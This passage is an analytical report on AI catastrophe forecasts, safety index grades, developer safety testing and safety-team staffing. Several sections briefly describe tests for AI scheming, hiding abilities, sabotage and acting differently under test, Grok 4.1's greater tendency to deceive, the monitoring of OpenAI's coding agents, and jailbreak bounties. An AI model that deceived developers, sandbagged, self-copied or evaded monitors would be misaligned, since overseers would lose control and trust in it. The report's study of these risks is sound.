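The calculation also averages the risk over the rest of the century, but Noetel writes that Australians "currently" face it. The superforecasters thought most of the danger lay decades ahead. For the period to 2030, they gave a 0.01% chance of catastrophe and a 0.0001% chance of extinction. That is about 11,000 expected deaths a year, or about 70 times aviation's toll. The AI experts were more worried about the near future, and their forecasts to 2030 imply about 3,700 times aviation's toll.

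The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe of this size at 2% over the whole century, and the estimate of 632,000 deaths a year comes entirely from that 2%. Investigators can count aviation deaths every year and see whether airlines are improving, but a year without an AI catastrophe is almost no evidence of whether the forecast was right.

The multiple does not measure any company's conduct either. The forecasters made one estimate for all AI, so the number is the same however thoroughly a developer tests its models. Their estimates also include deliberate misuse and already account for the precautions they expected companies and governments to take.

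### Whether the forecasts can bear the weight

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within about two years. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence about their accuracy on technical subjects or over many decades. The experts' forecasts may reflect who chose to take part. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the finding that about 42% of experts, but only 9% of superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. Many people in that movement worry about AI catastrophe, and experts who already took the subject seriously may have been more willing to spend months on such a tournament.

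Unfamiliarity with safety research may explain some of the lower estimates of catastrophic risk that experts give. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But the concern may have come first, since people who worry about a risk are more likely to read about it.

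The tournament organisers also rewarded participants for predicting the others' answers, because nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet. The best fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave lower risks, as did the best fifth of AI experts (only five people). The same calculation on their forecasts gives much smaller multiples, especially for the experts.

| Forecasters and period | Catastrophe | Extinction | Expected deaths, compared with aviation |
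|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, to 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 4,200 times |
| Best fifth of superforecasters, to 2100 | 1.82% | 0.088% | 1,900 times |
| AI experts, to 2100 | 12% | 3% | 30,000 times |
| Best fifth of AI experts, to 2100 | 3% | 0.24% | 3,800 times |
| Superforecasters, to 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 70 times |

The way a question asks for a probability may affect the answers more than the choice of respondents does. Another comment on the announcement cites a survey in which members of the public gave risks of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in …") than in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and thought it would be weaker among tournament participants. It would have to be far weaker to leave the 4,000-fold gap intact.

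### Newer forecasts

The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, so its forecasts are old by the standards of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The survey used the same threshold for a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, but respondents gave forecasts for different speeds of AI progress. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

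The newer range is almost the same as the old one, which ran from 2.13% (superforecasters) to 12% (experts). If we count 800 million deaths per catastrophe and add nothing for extinction, the 2026 forecasts imply a yearly death toll 1,400 to 7,100 times that of aviation. Noetel's lower figure of 4,000 times is within that range.

The forecasters also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths (about the toll of a small airliner crash) or $100 billion in damage. Nearly all the expected deaths in Noetel's comparison come from disasters millions of times larger. The median expert gave a 62% chance that the smaller disaster would happen by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%, so even the experts thought it quite possible that it would not happen by then. Members of the public put the chance at only 35%, which suggests that people who demand very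 high safety do not necessarily expect the worst.

A third set of forecasts is more alarming, but harder to compare with plane crashes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 by the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Noetel was one of the core researchers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations added no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

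"Catastrophe" had a broader meaning in this study. It could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion or the worldwide collapse of democracy. One expert may have pictured a pandemic and another a stock market crash, so the percentages can't be converted into expected deaths. Saeri and colleagues say their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes in the definitions could move some risks above or below 10%.

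When the experts in their study assumed that organisations would take pragmatic precautions, only five of the 24 kinds of risk remained above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%. The experts evidently thought that precautions would make a real difference, but did not expect them to make AI anywhere near as safe as commercial flight.

### The case for making the comparison

Noetel's argument for regulation does not depend on the exact multiple. If the superforecasters overestimated the risk a hundredfold, AI's expected death toll would still be 42 times aviation's. It would be no higher than aviation's only if AI had at most a 1 in 71,000 chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 and caused no other deaths. Hardly any published forecast is that low, and one would have to be very confident to say that the true risk is that low.

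The article is partly a reply to Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, which argues that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort" because badly designed rules could slow innovation. Noetel answers that distrust is already slowing adoption. Asked what stops people using AI, 57% of SARA respondents named privacy and 32% named distrust of the companies that make it. About nine in ten said safeguards such as mandatory testing of the most advanced systems, independent audits and incident reporting would increase their trust.

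This is a reasonable argument for regulating AI, but it has little to do with plane crashes. Someone who avoids chatbots because they fear their medical questions will leak may not care much whether the developer has tested its model's ability to help with biological weapons. The 74% who worried that the government would regulate too little, rather than too much, could not choose a middle option.

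Nobody can currently show that an advanced AI system has less than a 1 in 71,000 chance of contributing to a global disaster. If that is what the 94% want, much of the gap is a reasonableness gap. But people who want aviation's safety standards may want its institutions, such as approval before an aircraft carries passengers and independent investigation after a crash. AI companies and governments could copy many of these without knowing the probability of extinction. Where no rule yet requires them, their absence is part of the standards gap.

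### Delay and a 1% risk

SARA also asked respondents whether they would delay advanced AI to reduce its risks. Noetel reports that 80% would support a ten-year delay to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would support a 50-year delay, although many respondents would not live to see the end of it.

These questions specify how long the delay would be, unlike the polls that mention only slower development. They still leave out a drawback of waiting, since Noetel's account of them doesn't mention foreign competition, which weakened American support for caution in Public First's poll. Respondents also had to assume that waiting would cut the risk tenfold. That is optimistic but not absurd, since the Forecasting Research Institute's experts saw a fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress.

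In another question with larger benefits, half of respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. With 933 respondents, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so it is not clear which side was in the majority.

If a catastrophe means the death of a tenth of humanity, a 1% chance of one by 2100 carries an expected death toll about 700 times that of aviation. At least 44% of respondents must have both expected AI to be as safe as flying and not refused this risk. Even the 0.5% risk that remained after the ten-year delay is about 360 times aviation's level, though people who supported the delay may have wanted the risk to fall further.

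Some respondents may have changed their minds once they saw what AI could offer in return. Others probably never connected the questions, since few people know that a 1% chance of global catastrophe is hundreds of times worse than the airlines' record. The public's tolerance therefore seems to range from 1 in 71,000 to more than 1 in 100, depending on how the question is asked. Still, the answers suggest that most Australians would give up years of progress to reduce a risk they believed to be several per cent.

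### Limits in aviation, nuclear power and medicine

Regulators in other industries have had to decide how much risk is tolerable, and they rarely do it by copying another industry's death toll.

American aviation rules set the permitted probability of a failure according to how severe its consequences would be. A failure that slightly increases the crew's workload can happen fairly often, but one that would destroy the aircraft must be expected to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goal is that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that its neighbours already face. At the accident rates of the 1980s, that addition came to about 1 in 2 million a year.

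Medicine has no single limit on acceptable harm, because regulators weigh a drug's harms against its benefits. They may approve a cancer drug with dangerous side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. Impurities don't benefit the patient, so the limits on them can be strict. An international guideline on impurities that damage DNA aims to keep the extra lifetime risk of cancer to about 1 in 100,000.

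The superforecasters' estimate of AI risk comes out very differently against each of these yardsticks.

| Yardstick | Level | Forecast AI risk, compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation's record | 150 deaths a year worldwide | 4,200 times |
| Impurities in medicines | 1 in 100,000 over a lifetime | 600 times |
| Living near a nuclear plant | 1 in 2 million a year | 160 times |
| Aircraft design, for each type of catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion per flight hour | 9 times, hour for hour |

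The comparisons are rough. The medical limit is for cancer, which is not always fatal, and the last row understates an aircraft's total permitted risk because an aircraft has many parts that could each fail catastrophically. But the table shows that the "4,000 times" figure depends heavily on using aviation's record as the benchmark. If Noetel had used the nuclear goal, the same forecasts would have produced a headline figure of 160.

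Regulators also have experience with rare, very large disasters. For much of the range covered by the US Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines on dams, a dam whose collapse would kill 1,000 people has to be ten times less likely to fail than one whose collapse would kill 100. Engineers routinely make such comparisons, which partly answers the complaint that forecasts of rare disasters shouldn't be compared with counted deaths. However, engineers can estimate a dam's chance of failing from the records of other dams and the strength of its materials. AI forecasters have no record of past catastrophes and must rely much more on judgement.

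Like the medical approach, the gamble over climate change and longer lives offers a benefit in return for the risk. But a patient who accepts a dangerous treatment usually risks only their own life. If half the population accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe, the people who refused would face it too.

### Setting a limit for AI

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asks AI companies to prove that they can reduce the risk of losing control of AI to 1 in 100 million a year, a standard borrowed from nuclear power. The superforecasters' 2.13%, spread evenly over 75 years, is about 1 in 3,500 a year, although it includes disasters in which people misuse AI they still control.

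Russell's limit is 50 times stricter than the American goal for the risk that a nuclear plant accident kills someone living nearby. A stricter limit makes sense for an event that could kill far more people than a reactor accident, but it is hard to prove that a company has met it. Nuclear engineers break an accident down into steps, such as a pump failing and then its backup failing, and estimate the probability of each. Researchers have begun to adapt this method to AI by having assessors write down how a system could cause harm, how likely each path is and what evidence supports the estimate. Many of these estimates have little evidence behind them, and multiplying several guesses can give a very small but unreliable number.

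A limit could still be useful even if nobody can prove compliance, because it would put the burden of proof on the developer. A company that could not estimate the risk from its next model would fail to meet Russell's rule, but the same ignorance would let it go ahead if regulators had to prove danger first. In the SARA survey, 72% of respondents chose managing risks over driving innovation, but the question did not cover who should bear the burden of proof.

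## Safety testing at the leading developers: expert grades and company answers

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta test their main models for dangerous abilities before release and let some outsiders test them too. Other leading developers publish much less evidence of testing, and some publish none. The fullest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven reviewers graded nine developers on evidence the institute had collected by 3 June, and five of the companies answered its questionnaire.

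The index covers those four (Google through its laboratory, Google DeepMind) as well as Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and Mistral from France. The evidence on testing mostly concerns one flagship model from each, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI had previewed a newer model by the end of June, so the grades describe practice in the spring of 2026.

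### What a well-tested release involves

A developer first chooses which dangers to test for. The usual list includes help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and "scheming", in which a model deceives its developer or works against it. Staff then write tasks that would reveal each ability. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 questions about problems in 52 laboratory procedures and compared its answers with those of 12 people with PhDs. The questions were so hard that a score of 36.4% would have beaten about 80% of the experts. OpenAI also tested whether the model could carry out an attack from start to finish in 15 simulated computer networks.

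A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may look harmless in such tests even if it has the knowledge to fulfill them. Testers therefore try to draw out its full ability, which specialists call *elicitation*. They may use a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse, give it software tools, or allow it many attempts. Meta tested whether its model, Muse Spark, could solve a hacking challenge within 30 tries.

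Developers can go further and train a copy of the model to be good at a dangerous task, as a determined attacker might. OpenAI told the institute that it had not done this for GPT-5.5. It considered testing the helpful-only version sufficient because it does not release GPT-5.5's weights, the numbers an attacker would need to retrain the model. OpenAI did run such tests on gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download.

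Even a model that answers every question correctly may not help an amateur much in a real laboratory. Researchers can test this with an *uplift trial*, in which one group works with the model and another has only the internet. None of the nine developers reported an uplift trial for the model under review. Anthropic had run one for the previous version of Claude Opus, and Panoplia Laboratories had run one in which novices used models that included an older Gemini model. A developer that releases a new model every few months may not have time to finish a trial before each release.

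The developer then compares the results with the thresholds in its safety framework and decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back. Meta concluded that Muse Spark without safeguards posed a "high risk" of helping with chemical or biological weapons. It released the model after judging that safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biological and cyber abilities, one level below "Critical".

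These decisions depend partly on judgement. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 could not yet automate Anthropic's research, partly because of the impression that the officer in charge of its safety policy had formed from colleagues' daily work with the model. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of one set of hacking challenges at the first attempt, so a more dangerous model could score only slightly higher on the same test. Anthropic acknowledged the problem and said it was looking for new measures.

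Finally, the developer publishes a system card, which Google calls a model card.

### How the reviewers graded the companies

| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
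| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Risk assessment, which covers testing, is one of six subjects that count equally towards the overall grade, along with current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of very powerful AI), governance and information sharing. This is why xAI has a failing grade overall but a better grade for risk assessment than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

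The Future of Life Institute gave the reviewers evidence on 37 indicators, six of them about risk assessment. Each reviewer assigned letter grades in the subjects they knew. The institute converted the letters to numbers, averaged them within each subject and then averaged the six subject scores.

The institute evidently rounds down when it converts a score to a letter grade. If it had rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic's 2.66 would have become a B- (worth 2.7) and xAI's 0.65 a D-. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text, and only the C is consistent with rounding down. Newspapers correctly reported that no company did better than a C+, but Anthropic was only 0.04 points short of a B-.

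The institute set no weights for the indicators within a subject, so one reviewer could care most about outside testing and another about the range of dangers tested. It also keeps individual grades confidential. A C+ average could come from an A- and a D, so the public can't tell whether the reviewers agreed about the three leaders.

On the institute's grading scale, a C in risk assessment means partial testing with "little external input", and a B means robust testing with limited outside review. OpenAI used at least five outside organisations, so the reviewers must have marked it down partly for other reasons. They mentioned several shortcomings that all the companies shared, including having no uplift trials or independent audits. One reviewer thought the companies defined dangerous abilities too narrowly and didn't explain how they chose them.

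The reviewers may also be stricter than most experts. The institute, itself a campaign group, chose the panel, and two of the seven reviewers founded advocacy groups. One of them, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". Strictness could have lowered every company's grade, but it alone would not explain why Anthropic's score was eight times Mistral's.

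The evidence behind the grades is a bigger problem than the panel that gave them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rest largely on public documents and news reports. The institute admits that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just discloses too little, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. An F in risk assessment officially means "no credible assessment", but the reviewers could only establish that the company had not published one.

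This matters especially for the Chinese companies. China requires security assessments before the release of generative AI services, but no binding national rule covers catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. A Chinese developer may therefore have tested its model carefully for content the government bans while publishing nothing about the dangers the reviewers cared about.

The grades also don't measure how a product behaves once people use it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the grades don't certify the safety of individual models in production.

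Four companies received lower grades than in the previous edition, published in December 2025, and only Meta received a higher one. But the institute had since added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. These changes could cause a small drop in a company's grade even if its safety testing stayed the same.

### What the companies answered

The institute emailed a 35-question survey to all nine companies in April 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, though some left many questions blank. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not reply, though xAI had answered for the previous edition. The table shows the answers on testing, with additions from the evidence file that the institute gave its reviewers.

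| Company | Did outsiders test the model before release? | Did they finish before broad internal deployment? | Did the company release the version it had tested? | Must it tell authorities about an unacceptable risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No answer | Yes | No answer |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | No written policy |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | No answer | No, it made minor changes | It "aims" to share information |
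| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No answer |
| Z.ai | No | Does not apply | Yes | Probably yes, to a regulator |

Mistakes or gaps in the published survey make some of these answers hard to match to companies. Google's reply about the tested version, which discusses Gemini, also appears in OpenAI's column, evidently by mistake. According to the evidence file, OpenAI released the version it had tested. The positive answer about telling a regulator is most likely Z.ai's, but the layout makes this somewhat uncertain.

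OpenAI said that outside testers finished only after many teams inside the company had access to the model for normal use. Some of those tests may have begun earlier, since OpenAI's answer covers only when they finished. Meta said its outside tests came before this kind of internal use. The institute's summary wrongly describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose the order.

The order matters because a company's own staff may connect a new model to its code and computer systems. OpenAI told the institute that a model with strong hacking skills could be dangerous at this stage, and that if it also tended to sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere, it "could plausibly succeed". The company says another AI system monitors its internal coding agents and alerts staff to suspicious actions.

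Most of the Americans who told Verasight that they wanted outside review "before deployment" probably meant before public release. OpenAI's model was reviewed before public release, but not before thousands of employees used it. No pollster seems to have asked about internal deployment, so it is unclear whether the public would also want review before that.

Of the five companies, only Google said it had changed its model after the final safety tests. It described the changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro as "very minor" fine-tuning (additional training). That may well be right, but outsiders can't check it. Google acknowledged that the model card's summary had not mentioned the changes.

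The last question was whether a written policy requires the company to notify outside authorities if tests show a risk too high for release, even if it never releases the model. OpenAI has no such policy. Google says in its safety framework that it aims to share relevant information with governments where this would help safety, which leaves the decision to Google. Anthropic and Meta apparently left the question blank, although both have published procedures for reporting some risks or incidents to authorities.

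Governments may still learn of an alarming ability even if the company has no duty to report it. American and British government institutes tested GPT-5.5 before its release and would probably have noticed such an ability in the areas they examined. But they would not necessarily hear about a model that OpenAI tested, judged too dangerous to release and kept for internal use.

### Outside testers and their limits

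The companies report that outsiders tested four of the nine flagship models before release. Z.ai said it had commissioned no such tests, and the other four companies have published nothing to show that they did, so the true number is between four and eight. The four include the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so outside testing probably covers a much larger share of use than of models, at least outside China.

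The number of outside testers varied by company. Anthropic named only the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which tested whether Opus 4.7 could attack a simulated corporate network and looked for signs that the model might act against its developer's wishes. One reviewer complained of Anthropic's "minimal external footprint". OpenAI listed the UK institute, its American counterpart (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), and specialist organisations in biology, hacking and deception. Meta used eight outside organisations, including the consulting firm Deloitte.

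Outside testers had continuous access to GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for two to three weeks at most. OpenAI and Meta gave some testers a helpful-only version, and Google switched off the safety filters relevant to each tester's subject. All three companies capped the number of questions testers could ask, but the caps were higher than those for ordinary customers. METR, a non-profit that studies how well AI carries out long tasks, lacked the capacity to test GPT-5.5 directly, so it chose not to.

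Many outside testers also depend on the developer for money. Google pays its testers, and OpenAI offers to pay all of its own, although some decline. Both companies say that payment never depends on the results. Testers still have an incentive to please the developer, because one that embarrasses it may not get access to the next model. OpenAI says that only the two government institutes and METR had no financial ties to it.

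Developers also have some control over what the public learns. OpenAI has the final say on what its system cards contain, and testers need its approval to publish pre-release results. Google writes its own summary of testers' findings. But OpenAI has allowed some criticism and correction. For example, METR published a report on an earlier OpenAI model and said the company's review had not changed METR's conclusions.

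Independent experts, the public's first choice as testers in the Gallup survey, did test the four leading developers' models. But they had only a few weeks, and in some cases the developer paid them and decided what they could publish. None of the nine companies reported asking outsiders to check the quality of its own safety tests, which would be closer to a financial audit. An Illinois law will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, although these will examine whether a developer follows its safety framework and other legal duties. Until such rules take effect, the lack of audits is mostly part of the standards gap.

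### Late, thin and missing system cards

Developers have sometimes released a model first and published the system card later, or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It had called the March version experimental and said documentation would follow. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. It said GPT-4.1 was not a "frontier" model, meaning one of the most capable at the time.

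xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. In the meantime, the company's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but the public could not see the results.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation can speed up a fixed set of questions, but it is less likely to replace an expert who needs time to find an unexpected weakness. A year after the report, one outside tester had two to three weeks with GPT-5.5, compared with the six months that one tester of GPT-4 had described.

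A model card can also be published on time but contain little information. In its November 2025 card for Grok 4.1, xAI did not give the model a risk level or report any tests of the model's ability to automate AI research. It did disclose that the model was more inclined to deceive and manipulate than its predecessor. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of tests for dangerous abilities in the documents for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba Cloud's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3.

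Z.ai said it had released the version of its GLM-5 model that it had tested for safety, but gave no details of the tests. Its technical report does include a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which measures how well an AI system can find security flaws in real software. Z.ai presented this score as an achievement, whereas Anthropic used CyberGym to judge whether Opus 4.7 was dangerous.

Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro referred readers to a longer safety report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for details of its methods. Google told the institute that it considered Gemini 3 Pro its last "new" flagship under its safety framework. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating a long report after a small update, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know about the model they are using. Google's own tests had found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor.

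In these cases, Google and OpenAI justified a late, missing or short card by saying that the model was experimental, not at the frontier, or not really new. Each classification may have been sensible, but the company made it alone. Most Americans in the Verasight poll supported a law requiring companies to publish safety results for their "most powerful" systems. Under such a law, somebody would still have to decide which systems count.

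### How much developers disclose overall

A second index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025), measures openness in general. It scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, on topics such as training data, computing power, safety measures and economic effects. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about the data and computing power they used for training, and about how people used their models after release.

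The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the test. They introduced new indicators, made several old ones stricter and added companies they had never scored before, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Some of the 18-point fall therefore comes from these changes. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Adding companies can't have lowered Meta's score, but the stricter indicators may explain part of the drop.

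Differences between companies in the same year are more reliable. Stanford University (2025) scored 13 companies on the same indicators and found three clusters, with averages of about 75, 35 and 15 points. IBM scored highest. Competition and the fear of helping misuse evidently don't make openness impossible. The researchers at Stanford HAI conclude that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

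A company could score high without testing its models well, because the score also counts disclosures about subjects such as training data and electricity use. Most of the indicators cover subjects other than safety results, so an average of 40 points doesn't mean that companies publish 40% of those results.

### Where developers do more than the public asks

Some testing goes further than anything in the polls. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards and let it read the reasoning of the AI systems that watch for misuse, so that the institute's experts could look for weaknesses more easily. Government experts already do some of the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, something fewer than half of Americans asked for in the Gallup survey, but the companies could withdraw the experts' access.

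Developers also test for dangers that most people probably haven't thought of. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all look for signs that a model hides its abilities, might sabotage research or behaves differently when it recognises a test. In an experiment with human participants, Google found that Gemini manipulated their beliefs more effectively than a comparison without AI.

Several companies pay outsiders to find weaknesses after release. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt to bypass GPT-5.5's safeguards on all five biological test questions, and Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a comparable discovery. Participants in both programmes must keep their findings confidential. xAI's programme rewards people who find ordinary security flaws but excludes the model's behaviour.

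Companies have shown caution most clearly by keeping some models from the general public. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used operating systems and browsers, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic judged it too dangerous to release without tight restrictions. In June the company publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

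Most Americans in the Verasight poll supported a power to block risky systems, and the Commerce Department came close to using such a power with Fable 5. But it relied on export controls, a much narrower power meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign users, and it used them only after the model was on sale.

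## Safety teams: their size, resources and authority

The leading AI developers rarely disclose how many people they employ on safety. The best public estimate, a newspaper columnist's count from March 2026, is about 3.4% of staff at four companies. Even a large team may have little power. OpenAI's safety advisers can recommend holding back a model, but the chief executive can release it anyway.

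### Four kinds of safety work

A "safety team" may do any of four jobs. Some staff build safeguards for current products, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Others look for people abusing the products, such as fraudsters using a chatbot to write scam emails, and close their accounts. Testers check whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Researchers study future systems, including how people could supervise an AI that understands its task better than they do.

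A company's safety headcount means little unless the company says which jobs it counts. A company could double its safety staff by hiring people to review abuse reports, without adding anyone to study whether its next model might deceive its developers.

In its 2026 questionnaire, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to name their technical safety research teams, distinguish product safety from longer-term research, and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff. Only Z.ai gave a number, reporting "10+" people in a Safety Center that works on immediate product safety, such as filters and defences against users who try to get around a model's safeguards. Most of that work falls outside the research the institute asked about.

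OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic named four teams "and more", and Meta named two. None of the three gave staff numbers, so their lists show the range of their work but not the size of their teams. Google DeepMind apparently left the question blank.

xAI did not answer the questionnaire, and the institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. Somebody at xAI does at least some safety work, since the company has published test results for its models.

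### Safety staff as a share of all staff

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called the figures behind this a rough estimate. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, reports about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It lists roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which would leave about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

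OpenAI's share can be estimated separately. The *Financial Times* reported in the same month that the company had 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year (cited in Evans, 2026).

| Assumption | Safety staff | All staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, Olson's count | 373 | 11,000 | 3.4% |
| OpenAI, reported figures | 200 | 4,500 | 4.4% |
| OpenAI, if half of the 200 work only on current products and one leaves them out | 100 | 4,500 | 2.2% |
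| OpenAI, if the count missed 200 people who monitor abuse | 400 | 4,500 | 8.9% |
| OpenAI after its planned growth, with no new safety staff | 200 | 8,000 | 2.5% |

The third and fourth rows use invented numbers, but they show how much the result depends on the definition of a safety role. Olson's method is not public, and Mentat notes that his count comes without such a definition. A cautious estimate is that between 2% and 9% of OpenAI's staff worked on safety in early 2026, depending on how safety staff are counted.

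The last row shows a different problem. If OpenAI hired 3,500 salespeople and engineers, its safety share would fall by almost half even if every safety researcher stayed. To keep the share at 4.4%, it would have to hire about 155 more safety staff. Safety staff as a share of researchers would be a better measure of the company's priorities, but OpenAI has not provided the staff breakdown needed to calculate it.

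*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts only technical safety researchers, across companies, universities and non-profits. It estimates that there were 604 in 2025, about a quarter more than an earlier model had predicted. Olson's count for the four companies equals about 60% of that total, but it probably includes many people who work on product safeguards. The 2025 analysis may also undercount researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because its estimates for them are based partly on their published research.

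Without polls on safety staffing, it is unclear whether any of these shares would disappoint the public. There is also no obvious correct share, because a company that automates much of its testing may need fewer testers. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon. As companies automate more of this work, the computing power they devote to safety may be a more informative measure than headcount.

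### The promise of 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over four years. Safety researchers need computing power because many of their experiments involve training models and running them thousands of times.

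OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which it could provide over four years. The promise did not cover computing power acquired later. If the company had secured 100 units by that date and later had 1,000, the team would still be due only 20 units, or 2% of the new total.

Fortune reported that the team never received the computing power it was promised, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Sutskever and Leike left within hours of each other in May 2024, and their departures raised questions about the team's future, according to *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024). Leike said publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year into its four-year plan, and moved its work to other research groups.

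If Fortune's report is right, this is a clear performance gap, because OpenAI set the standard itself. To measure the shortfall, outsiders would need to know how much computing power the team requested and how much it received.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most capable models during training and testing takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what those models use to run. This is a substantial amount, but it goes to monitoring existing models, whereas the 2023 promise of 20% was for research into controlling future ones.

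### Teams that ended, merged or moved

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly since then. A former researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) said that by August 2024, nearly half of the staff who had once focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, had left. That October, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving.

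A third team, Mission Alignment, ended in February 2026. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July, according to Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left*. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left days later. OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose job expanded to vice-president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

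The *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. In *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), a spokesperson says the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all of whom report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects, but they disagree about whether that arrangement is still a Preparedness team.

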